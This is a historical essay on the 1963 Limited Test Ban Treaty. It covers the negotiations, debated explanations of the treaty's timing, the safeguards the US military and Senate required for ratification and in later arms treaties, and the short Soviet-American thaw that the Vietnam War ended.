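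The December offer was a concession, since Moscow had refused all inspections for a year, but it only restored what Moscow had offered in 1960. It also rested on a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy minister on 30 October that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten, and the American interpreter supported his account. Kennedy (1963) explained the error in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* and wrote that he had hoped Moscow would raise its own figure in return for the American reduction. He also objected to limiting inspections to earthquake zones, because a tremor outside those zones would be especially suspicious.

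The two leaders also disagreed about automatic seismic stations, sealed "black boxes" that would record tremors without staff. Khrushchev offered three on Soviet territory. Kennedy replied that the proposed sites lay outside the most active earthquake zones, where instruments would be most useful for identifying natural tremors. American officials did not believe the boxes could replace inspectors.

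Talks in New York in January 1963 failed over the number of inspections. *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (1984) recalls that Washington later came down to seven, and Burr and Montford found that Kennedy had privately authorised Foster to settle for five, two more than Khrushchev had offered. But the Soviet negotiators showed no interest in any number above three, and the sides had still not agreed how inspections would work. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". A few months earlier the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had passed military secrets to the West, which may have hardened Khrushchev's view of inspectors.

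Five months after the Cuban crisis, the two governments were no closer to a treaty. The crisis had made both leaders more willing to talk, but Khrushchev still wanted a complete ban with very few inspections and dismissed a partial one until late spring.

### The American University speech and the Moscow talks

In April Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to peace and to the Soviet Union, and recalled how much that country had suffered in the Second World War. He promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Some of the wording came from Cousins. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

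The speech improved relations but did not propose a partial treaty. Kennedy was still seeking a complete ban, and his advisers had low expectations. Four days after the speech, Rusk told colleagues he had no illusions about the prospects and called the mission the president's "last chance" for an understanding. At the end of June the Americans and British agreed to try for a complete ban first and fall back on the three-environment treaty if that failed.

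Khrushchev made the fallback possible in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, when he called for a ban in the three environments and no longer demanded a suspension of underground tests. He accused the West of wanting inspections to gather intelligence. He also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, and State Department analysts could not tell whether he would insist on signing the two agreements together.

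The American envoy was Averell Harriman, who had dealt with Khrushchev before, and the British envoy was Lord Hailsham. They met Khrushchev on 15 July and raised a complete ban first, as instructed. He withdrew every concession he had made on inspections. He said Western promises that inspectors would not spy reminded him of a cat promising to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, told Kimball and Boese that the Americans had also telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, and nobody answered. Moscow would have needed these experts for serious talks on underground testing.

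With that question closed, Harriman, Hailsham and Gromyko completed the text in ten days. They dropped an American clause that would have permitted nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, because Khrushchev thought people around the world would not understand it. They put off the non-aggression pact by mentioning it only in the final communiqué.

Withdrawal was harder to settle. To win over the Senate, the White House needed a way to leave the treaty if China began testing. Harriman's draft allowed a country to leave if nuclear explosions violated the treaty, but Gromyko refused any mention of explosions, perhaps because it would suggest that Washington was pressing Moscow to deal with China. They agreed that a country could withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty had endangered its supreme interests.

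Each party to the Limited Test Ban Treaty promises not to carry out nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water, and to prevent them at any place under its control. The treaty allows underground explosions as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that conducts them. It has no expiry date and requires three months' notice of withdrawal. It does not provide for inspections, so each country relies on its own instruments to monitor the others.

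The envoys initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call it the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War. ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, attributes the speed of the Moscow talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, after Kennedy accepted the military's conditions. It entered into force on 10 October, when the three governments deposited their ratifications. Khrushchev (1963) wrote to Kennedy that day to mark the event.

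### Bunn's case for the crisis

George Bunn was general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency during these events. According to Bidgood's 2022 *Foreign Policy* article, *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility*, Bunn later argued that the Cuban crisis helped the treaty by awakening "American and Soviet interest in seeking accommodation" and by giving Kennedy "enhanced authority" to get a test ban through the Senate.

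The letters of October and December 1962 support the first claim. Khrushchev linked the two subjects himself, then made an offer on inspections that he had refused a year earlier. Bunn's claim is also more careful than some later versions. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes the crisis as the first impetus for true nuclear arms control, but negotiators had already been working on a test ban for four years when it began. Bunn knew this well. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962) lists him as present at a hearing on the subject a month before the crisis.

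His second claim is harder to confirm. Kennedy had faced down Khrushchev in public, so senators could less easily accuse him of weakness. But in April 1963, six months after the crisis, conservatives in both parties were attacking his negotiating position as too soft on verification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also opposed a complete ban. Whatever authority Kennedy had gained did not extend to a treaty that depended on inspections. The treaty he sent to the Senate avoided the dispute over inspections, but he still campaigned hard for it. It passed with 14 more votes than he needed, but the margin does not show how much of the support was due to the crisis and how much to the treaty's modest terms.

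Bidgood accepts that the crisis catalysed existing plans by giving both leaders a stronger reason to agree, but stresses that it also left deep mistrust, which made agreement harder. In November 1962 Kennedy told Khrushchev that the discovery of the missiles had been "a deep and dangerous shock". In Bidgood's account, progress on arms control was almost impossible for eight months, until Kennedy halted atmospheric testing in June 1963.

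### China, Germany and fallout

The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing fits the treaty's timing better than the Cuban Missile Crisis does. Mao Zedong's government was building a nuclear bomb and rejected Khrushchev's policy of coexistence with the West. On 5 July, three days after the East Berlin speech, Soviet and Chinese party leaders began talks in Moscow, which went badly. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China as the only country that refused to cooperate on an emotional subject. Gromyko's wife made a similar point to the American ambassador at a reception, saying that once the treaty existed, Moscow could "call [Beijing] to account" for its first nuclear test. While Khrushchev still hoped to repair the alliance with China, a treaty with Washington would have made that harder, but by July 1963 he had much less to lose.

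One part of the Chinese explanation is weak. Kennedy hoped that Moscow might join him in acting against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not respond to Harriman's hints and said that China would be "more restrained" once it had the bomb. Khrushchev seems to have wanted a political advantage over Beijing more than a way to stop its weapons.

The missile crisis probably contributed to the treaty indirectly, by worsening the Soviet quarrel with China, which made agreement with Washington more attractive. Beijing accused Khrushchev of retreating over Cuba. He replied in a speech to the Soviet parliament on 12 December 1962, reported in Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Hits Communist China*, that his understanding with Kennedy was "a triumph of sanity" and that he would resist "dogmatists" who were willing to risk nuclear war.

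The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), sees the treaty as part of a larger, mostly unwritten settlement centred on Germany. West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons, American troops would stay there, and Moscow would stop threatening West Berlin. Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb, and they disliked an American plan for NATO allies to jointly operate a fleet armed with nuclear missiles because it might give West Germans a share in such weapons. Kennedy gave Harriman considerable freedom to use this plan as a bargaining chip in Moscow. West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was bitter that Washington had not consulted him and feared that the treaty would amount to recognising East Germany.

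The German explanation accounts for what each side stood to gain but not for why they agreed in 1963, because Soviet worries on this subject were old. American analysts had suggested in March 1958 that Moscow saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb without giving up much, and Rusk discussed the two powers' shared interest in preventing this with Dobrynin in August 1962. Cameron emphasizes the superpowers' joint interest in keeping their dominance of the international system, which also helps explain why both wanted a treaty but doesn't explain the timing.

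The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* traces the treaty to public concern about the health effects of fallout as well as to the arms race. That concern explains why a ban on atmospheric tests was worth having even without a ban on all tests. But people had been protesting since 1954, nine years before the treaty. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public opinion alone probably would not have produced the treaty, and the shock of Cuba and Khrushchev's desperate wish to escape the cost of the arms race also contributed. The record number of tests in 1962 did make concern about fallout more urgent, independently of Cuba.

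On 30 July 1963 the CIA briefed the Joint Chiefs on Khrushchev's likely motives for agreeing to the treaty. Burr and Montford's summary of the briefing lists concern about the spread of nuclear weapons, the contest with China, and a desire to relax tensions in Europe so that he could cut defence spending. It does not list lingering fear from the Cuban Missile Crisis. The analysts were guessing, and they could not easily observe a leader's private fear, but their list suggests that informed people at the time could explain the treaty without the crisis.

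### Whether the leaders missed a larger agreement

Khrushchev wanted more than a test ban. At the meeting on 15 July he proposed the non-aggression pact, a freeze in military spending and a peace treaty with the two German states. Harriman and Hailsham listened politely and returned to the subject of a test ban. The historian Vojtech Mastny asks in the subtitle of *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* (2008) whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, a broader easing of tension between the two blocs.

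The argument that the West missed an opportunity is that Khrushchev was unusually willing to negotiate, and the West accepted only the test ban it had already drafted. But Washington had reasons to refuse the rest. A non-aggression pact would have implied acceptance of Germany's division, and the State Department expected it to split NATO. The pact would also have committed governments not to attack, but left in place all the forces that made an attack possible. Little in the American records suggests that Kennedy could have accepted Khrushchev's wider programme without a serious break with West Germany.

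The complete test ban was more plausibly the opportunity the leaders missed. It would have slowed the development of smaller warheads, several of which could fit on one missile. In early 1963 the two sides were only two inspections apart, if Kennedy's private figure is the right one. Even so, Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough, given the other disputes about how to verify a ban. The Joint Chiefs would also have fought a complete ban in the Senate. The partial treaty then reduced the pressure for a complete one by ending the fallout that had led to street protests, and testing continued underground for three more decades.

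### The test ban without the crisis

If Khrushchev had never sent missiles to Cuba, the negotiators would have met on 12 November 1962 with the partial ban nearly complete. Kennedy's letter of 8 October suggests that they might have finished by January, in which case the crisis delayed the treaty by seven months. But Kennedy was probably too optimistic. Khrushchev still wanted underground tests to stop for years, which Kennedy was not willing to promise. Khrushchev had also written his September letter while secretly moving missiles to Cuba, so it is poor evidence of what he would have conceded in a calmer year. He may have expected to bargain from a stronger position once the missiles were in place.

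A confrontation over Berlin was the other danger. Khrushchev had told Kennedy he was putting the German question "on ice" until after the American elections in November, and Kennedy expected a more serious challenge to West Berlin after that. Earlier confrontations had wrecked the summit of 1960 and ended the moratorium in 1961. A third might have done similar damage, and Khrushchev's failure in Cuba made him less likely to start one. Reducing that risk may have been the crisis's largest contribution to the treaty, whether or not either leader had become more afraid of nuclear war.

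Even without the Cuban crisis, fallout, the break with China and Soviet fears about Germany would have given Khrushchev reasons to sign, and the West had already proposed a draft. A partial ban at some point in the 1960s was therefore more likely than not, though it is less certain that it would have come in the summer of 1963. The best evidence would be Soviet records of why Khrushchev dropped the underground suspension between March and July, since the American documents contain only outsiders' guesses about his reasons.

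The date mattered because the two leaders who wanted the treaty would soon be out of power. Kennedy was killed in November 1963. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, two days before China exploded its first nuclear bomb. A treaty still under negotiation by then would have needed the support of new leaders in both countries.

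## What the US military and Senate demanded in return for treaties

After the foreign ministers signed the test ban in August 1963, Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and doubtful senators wanted to know what the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought. The Chiefs agreed to support the treaty if the government kept testing underground and kept its weapons laboratories strong. Such promises are called treaty safeguards. They are military programmes that a president offers to win domestic support for a treaty. Later presidents made similar bargains, and Democratic presidents usually had to offer more than Republican ones.

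### The Joint Chiefs' conditions

In mid-July, while Harriman was negotiating in Moscow, the Chiefs were still sceptical. One of their criteria, in the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, was that the Soviet Union must hold no important advantage in nuclear technology when the treaty was ratified. That criterion would have been hard to meet, because the Chiefs thought Soviet scientists were ahead in very large weapons.

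A month later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were more flexible in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They still wanted no Soviet lead that the United States could not overcome, no serious harm from successful cheating, and an easy way to withdraw. But they said a treaty that did not fully meet the first two conditions could still be acceptable if it brought enough other advantages.

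The Chiefs thought that under the treaty, Soviet scientists could probably catch up in small weapons by testing underground, while the United States could not catch up in the largest ones without testing in the atmosphere. But they had never thought the largest weapons important, and they judged that the United States was clearly ahead in its overall ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. They considered secret Soviet tests a relatively minor danger and worried more that Moscow might suddenly abandon the treaty and begin a long series of atmospheric tests it had already prepared.

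The Chiefs judged that the treaty's political benefits outweighed these disadvantages. They thought it might deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Their most serious reservation was that "a euphoria in the West" might make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defence.

They asked for four safeguards:

- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests
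- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Kennedy himself had argued for keeping laboratories busy. A letter to him, printed in *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital*, quoted his earlier warning that top scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

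### Teller and the Stennis subcommittee

Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, was the treaty's best-known opponent. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviet Union had probably gained a "decisive lead" from its tests of 1961 and 1962, and that Khrushchev now wanted to stop the United States from learning the same things. Teller worried most about missile defence. In his scenario, Moscow would build a defensive system, leave the treaty in a day and carry out hundreds of explosions within a week to check that it worked, while the United States would need months to respond.

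FAS's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter from a scientists' group that supported the treaty, records the replies. McNamara argued that the United States was stronger overall, although the Soviet Union led in weapons of tens of megatons and the two countries were about level in designing missile defences. He expected the treaty to slow Soviet progress and so prolong America's technological superiority. Harold Brown, by then the Pentagon's head of research, said the hard parts of missile defence were tracking many incoming objects and telling warheads from decoys, problems that had little to do with nuclear testing. His predecessor, Herbert York, thought missiles would always beat defences as long as the United States kept improving its missiles.

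In the debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), the committee's chairman, William Fulbright, exaggerated when he told senators that every witness but Teller thought the benefits outweighed the risks. FAS also lists John Foster, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Lewis Strauss, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, among the main opposing witnesses. The director of Los Alamos, the other big laboratory, supported the treaty.

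The Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, part of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was more hostile. Its chairman, John Stennis, had held hearings on test bans since September 1962. In *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications*, Stennis (1963) asked whether the country needed atmospheric tests to build a missile defence, to penetrate a Soviet one, and to ensure its own missiles would survive a surprise attack. He said the evidence had alarmed him and he would vote against the treaty. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers and long-range missiles, told senators in closed session that he opposed it too, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*.

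A few days later the subcommittee reported that the treaty had "serious—perhaps even formidable—military and technical disadvantages". FAS thought the report had less effect than it might have, partly because it quoted only three American generals and the Soviet defence minister. The Senate Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, also announced his support for the treaty the day the report came out.

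### Kennedy's campaign and the vote

Kennedy told aides that getting the treaty through the Senate would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", according to *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis on the campaign. The public already gave the treaty cautious support, according to *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963), published a week before the Moscow talks began. Kennedy wanted that support to be strong enough for senators to notice, and Cousins helped organise a citizens' committee to campaign for ratification. At *The President's News Conference* of 12 September, Kennedy pointed out that more than 90 governments had already signed.

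Dirksen and the Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, visited Kennedy on 9 September and suggested that he put his promises in writing. In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four of them covered the Chiefs' safeguards. He also confirmed that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war or imply recognition of East Germany. He promised to keep developing nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes and to seek agreement to use them in the atmosphere one day, although in Moscow Harriman had dropped the clause allowing this.

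In another assurance, Kennedy promised to act if anyone used Cuba, where Soviet troops remained, to get around the treaty. The missile crisis therefore gave senators a reason to distrust Moscow, as well as helping Kennedy in the Senate, as Bunn's argument about "enhanced authority" suggests. Supporters argued in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the Soviet leaders could be expected to keep their word, partly because Cuba had given them "a sobering glimpse" of nuclear war.

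The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1, and the full Senate approved it by 80 to 19. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) credits the letter with winning Dirksen's support and, through him, the Senate's.

### What the bargain did to testing

By the US government's count, excluding joint tests with Britain, the United States carried out 188 nuclear tests from 1951 to 1958, about 24 a year. In 1962 it carried out 96, more than half of them already underground. From 1964 to 1970 it averaged about 45 a year, all underground. The treaty ended the fallout from American atmospheric tests, but about two thirds of all American tests took place after 1963.

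The underground tests produced better weapons. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, said that without the tests the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. Those were the first American missiles to carry several warheads that could each hit a different target. Walske was defending his own programme, but the Chiefs had asked for underground tests in order to improve weapons.

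Other safeguards weakened over time. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Ford reduced the promise of prompt atmospheric testing to a "basic capability" in 1976 because underground tests had proved so useful and readiness was expensive. Congress banned all spending on that capability in 1993.

Historians know much less about what Soviet generals wanted, because Khrushchev needed no public vote and nobody held open hearings. The Soviet military had pressed him to resume testing in 1961. Cousins recalled Khrushchev complaining in April 1963 that his generals and atomic scientists wanted more tests. This evidence is second-hand, and Khrushchev had reason to exaggerate the pressure, since it made his offer of three inspections look generous. After China criticized the treaty, the Soviet government said publicly that it could still test underground, build more weapons and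 use them if attacked. These assurances resembled Kennedy's, but they don't show whether Khrushchev had made a deal with his military.

### From SALT I to New START

Nixon got the SALT I agreements through the Senate easily in 1972. Just before he signed them, the Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for new weapons, and the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, point out that Nixon conceded little by agreeing. He had already asked for more money for Trident, and Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway.

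Critics in Congress objected that the Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with more missiles. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat who had been an important supporter of the 1963 treaty, accepted the unequal numbers in return for an amendment he proposed calling for equal limits in any later agreement. Nixon backed the amendment, and his administration also removed officials from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly to please hawks.

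President Carter had to offer much more for SALT II. In June 1979, days before signing it, he approved the MX, a large new missile designed for ten warheads. The Chiefs supported the treaty, but Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The administration turned to Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator whom colleagues trusted on defence. Nunn wanted military spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, instead of the 3 per cent Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4 per cent on 12 December. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later that month ended the bargaining, and Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration.

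While the Threshold Test Ban Treaty awaited Senate approval, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused Moscow of exceeding the treaty's limit, which both governments had promised to observe in the meantime. When the Senate finally approved the treaty, by 98 to 0, it attached a softer version of the 1963 safeguards that called for "effective" underground testing instead of the "aggressive" testing required in 1963.

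The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, even though President Clinton had promised six safeguards. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty with those safeguards, and senators proposed making them binding on future presidents. Opponents feared that other countries could hide tests and that American weapons would become unreliable. Kennedy had answered similar worries in 1963 by promising more underground tests, but Clinton could not, because this treaty would have banned them.

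In 2010 President Obama needed Republican votes for New START, which limited American and Russian long-range warheads to 1,550 each. When he sent the treaty to the Senate, he promised $80 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, and he later raised this to about $85 billion. Jon Kyl, the Republican who did most of the bargaining, ultimately opposed the treaty, but Bob Corker, another Republican, supported it. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to Perry World House (2026).

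### Why hawks pay less

People often say that only a hawk like Nixon could have gone to China. Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove could have gone too, but at a higher price. They call that price the ratification premium. In their model, each politician values a level of military effort by the formula

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of the country's resources it spends on the military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about having an advantage over the rival. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

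Suppose, as an invented example, that the United States spends 15 per cent and its rival 10 per cent, and a treaty would cut these to 10 and 5. A hawk with g = 0.9 scores 1.39 without the treaty, 1.50 if both sides cut, and 1.35 if the rival cheats, so the hawk will sign only if the rival seems likely to comply. A dove with g = 0.4 scores 1.09 without the treaty, 1.17 if both cut, and 1.10 if the rival cheats, so the dove will sign either way.

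In one model of treaty ratification, the president knows whether the rival can be trusted, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. If the president is a hawk, the senator can infer from the signature that the treaty is probably safe. A dove's signature does not give that assurance, so the senator looks to an expert colleague who knows the facts and is hard to please. That colleague can demand a concession in return for an endorsement. The endorsement is still informative, because the expert would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty. If everyone can see the concession, a moderate one suggests that the treaty is safe. New weapons that the treaty does not cover are a natural concession, since an expert who gave an endorsement in exchange for a bridge or a dam would lose credibility.

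To test the argument, Kreps and colleagues compared SALT I with SALT II, and Bush's 2002 Moscow Treaty with New START. In both pairs, the Republican president won approval easily and the Democrat had to make expensive promises. The Moscow Treaty passed without opposition even though it had no verification system of its own. The researchers also listed the fifteen main treaties since 1945. The Senate approved all nine signed by Republican presidents and four of the six signed by Democrats, but the difference in approval rates was not statistically significant. The table shows the percentage of each party's voting senators in favour for six of the votes.

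| Treaty | President who signed | Vote | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy (D) | 80–19 | 83 | 76 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 98 | 98 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | 98 | 91 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton (D) | 48–51 | 100 | 7 |
| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush (R) | 95–0 | 100 | 100 |
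| New START | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 90 | 32 |

There are only four cases, and they differed in more than the presidents' reputations. Relations with Moscow were worse in 1979 than in 1972, and Russia had invaded Georgia before New START. Nunn fits the model poorly because the study's voting scores place him slightly to the left of the deciding senator, while the endorser who demands concessions in the model is more hawkish than that senator. The model also cannot distinguish real doubts about a treaty from a wish to deny the other party a success, and the Republican votes in 1999 and 2010 could reflect either.

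Easier ratification doesn't guarantee that hawks will make more agreements. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), another formal study, shows that a hawk's stronger threat to walk away can be a reason to reject a useful deal now and hope to renegotiate after an election.

### Did the safeguards save the treaties or empty them?

The administration's own forecasts suggest that the test ban was in less danger in 1963 than Kennedy feared. On 29 July, two weeks before the Chiefs issued their conditions, officials predicted 80 to 83 votes for the treaty, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*. The final count was 80, so the letter and the safeguards do not seem to have added many votes. They may have prevented losses, since officials probably assumed that the Chiefs would not oppose the treaty. The best evidence that the safeguards saved it is that the Chiefs made their support conditional.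 Their open opposition could have moved the fourteen or fifteen senators needed to defeat the treaty.

Others have thought the concessions too great. An essay in The New York Review of Books called the treaty the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion". Kimball and Boese agree that it drove testing underground without slowing the development of weapons, and describe this as a concession made to win the Chiefs' support. But the treaty did not ban underground tests, and Kennedy had already resumed them in 1961. Under the safeguards, the president promised to carry out the underground tests that the treaty only allowed, and the administration told senators that the programme would grow beyond its existing plans.

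The bargain therefore did little to weaken the treaty, which still ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere. It did more damage to the comprehensive ban that was supposed to follow, because laboratories, generals and senators now had a presidential promise of vigorous underground testing. Any later president who wanted to stop that testing would have to break the promise or offer concessions to be released from it. The debate also made Kennedy more cautious about further arms control. In September 1963 FAS noted widespread reports that the senators' reluctance was already discouraging his plans.

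## The thaw of 1963 and 1964 and how it ended

The United States and the Soviet Union took five more steps to improve relations between September 1963 and June 1964. Only one, a treaty on consulates, created a legal obligation, and it did not enter into force until 1968. By then neither of the leaders who had made the test ban was in power, the United States was at war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union had built hundreds of new missiles.

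| Date | Step | What it bound the two governments to do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 1963 | Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon mission | Nothing |
| 9 October 1963 | American wheat sale | Nothing beyond the individual contracts |
| 17 October 1963 | UN resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit | Nothing in law |
| 20 April 1964 | Parallel cuts in the production of nuclear material | Nothing; each government announced its own cut |
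| 1 June 1964 | Consular Convention | To notify each other of arrests and protect consular staff, from 1968 |

### Wheat, the Moon and weapons in orbit

Kennedy agreed in October 1963 to let private dealers sell surplus American wheat to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, he argued that Moscow could easily buy wheat elsewhere, while the sales would earn about $250 million and reduce a surplus that was expensive to store. He added that a refusal might convince Soviet leaders that Americans were too hostile or too timid to take further steps towards peace. But he denied that the decision was a new trade policy.

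The Soviet Union was supposed to buy 2.5 million tons of grain but, according to TIME, had bought only 1.7 million, for some $135 million, when it lost interest in 1964. Long delays, an angry Senate debate over credit and a boycott by American dockworkers had all annoyed Moscow, but the main reason seems to have been that it expected a good harvest. The sale therefore depended more on Soviet grain supplies than on any lessons the leaders had learned from the Cuban missile crisis.

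Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon mission, in a speech to the United Nations, was more ambitious. Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that day that Gromyko called the speech "very good". The Digital Public Library of America's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* describes the missile crisis as the catalyst for cooperation in space. But according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, Kennedy had suggested the idea to Khrushchev twice in June 1961, sixteen months before the crisis. Arthur Schlesinger, a presidential aide, had forgotten this when he was looking for something dramatic to put in the speech and wrote the offer into a draft.

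The offer alarmed members of Congress who had supported NASA's Apollo Moon programme. A House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested to $4.2 billion. In December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

In the same speech Kennedy accepted a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in space. When a reporter asked about this on 9 October, Kennedy replied that "there is not an agreement". Each government had said only that it did not intend to put such weapons in orbit. The United States had no military use for them, he said, but it had no way to verify what Moscow did. He preferred a declaration by the General Assembly, because other countries might one day be able to put weapons in orbit too.

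Eight days later, the UN General Assembly adopted *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963) without a vote. The resolution welcomed the two governments' stated intentions and called on all states to keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of space. Such resolutions are recommendations, so a country that ignored this one would have broken no legal duty.

### Cuts by "mutual example"

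President Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, announced the cuts in nuclear material on 20 April 1964. The Office of the Historian quotes him as promising that the cuts, together with earlier reductions, would lower plutonium production by 20 per cent and enriched uranium production by 40 per cent. Khrushchev made a parallel announcement in Moscow.

The Soviet promise was vaguer. In his *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, sent just beforehand, Khrushchev said he would stop building two large plutonium reactors but gave no figure for uranium. He wanted to base the Soviet cut on the total production of all NATO countries, and he did not know what France was planning. He called the method "mutual example," in which each government acted on its own and expected the other to do something similar. He suggested that the two governments use it next to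 reduce their troops in Germany.

This method required neither Senate approval nor agreement on inspections, and it left each side free to change its mind. Washington had hinted that it might accept inspection of closed plants, but according to the Office of the Historian, Khrushchev ignored the idea in his reply. Dobrynin explained that Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament". Neither leader was giving up much. Khrushchev wrote that the cuts were not a disarmament measure, and Johnson told reporters that the material was "unneeded". On the day of the announcement, the White House also published a progress report on the test ban safeguards, presumably to reassure the people who had demanded them.

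Serious talks on the Consular Convention began in 1960, according to *Consular Convention with the Soviet Union*, and formal negotiating sessions began in August 1963, the month the foreign ministers signed the test ban. Under the terms summarised in Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 50* (1967), if one country arrested a citizen of the other, it had to notify the other's consular officers within one to three days and allow them to visit. Consular staff would have immunity from criminal prosecution. The text published by the United Nations (1969) required the host country's consent for each consulate, so the convention did not itself open any.

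Even this modest treaty was hard to ratify. Johnson did not press for a Senate vote before the 1964 election because he wanted to avoid a fight with Republican hardliners. When he tried again in early 1967, Dirksen once more controlled the Republican votes Johnson needed, and TIME reported that Dirksen was inclined to oppose the treaty. The Senate approved the convention in March by 66 votes to 28, three more than the minimum.

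### From Kennedy's death to the bombing of North Vietnam

The two governments stayed in contact after Kennedy's assassination on 22 November 1963. The Office of the Historian describes a series of confidential messages in 1964 that Khrushchev called "our dialogue". Dobrynin also proposed a summit for that year. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered in January that a meeting would be hard to arrange and needed some "very large new step forward" to justify it. CIA analysts did not expect such a step. They thought Khrushchev wanted better relations so that he could spend less on defence, but would not make major concessions. They also thought he was secure enough to continue this policy for another year or so.

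In August 1964 American and North Vietnamese forces clashed in the Gulf of Tonkin. Johnson ordered air strikes, and Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia. These events were an important step towards the war that later damaged relations with Moscow, but they had little visible effect on relations at the time. The Office of the Historian attributes that summer's pause in negotiations to the American election campaign.

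Khrushchev's colleagues removed him on 14 October. American analysts thought his colleagues resented his erratic style, his preference for consumer goods over military programmes, and Moscow's loss of leadership in the communist world. Leonid Brezhnev took over the party and Alexei Kosygin became prime minister. Within days Johnson spoke of a "good beginning" with the new leaders, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Good U.S. Start With Kremlin*. In January 1965 he said he hoped they would visit the United States, and on 1 February they invited him to the Soviet Union.

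A few days later, while Kosygin was visiting Hanoi, communist forces attacked in South Vietnam and Johnson ordered air strikes on the North in reprisal. Moscow complained of an "obvious contradiction" between the bombing and Johnson's wish for a summit. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Moscow on 9 February and again on 4 March, clearly with official guidance. In July Harriman, who had negotiated the test ban, spent three hours with Kosygin and found him "completely negative". The next month the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, reported that the Soviet government had applied a "freeze" to relations because of the war.

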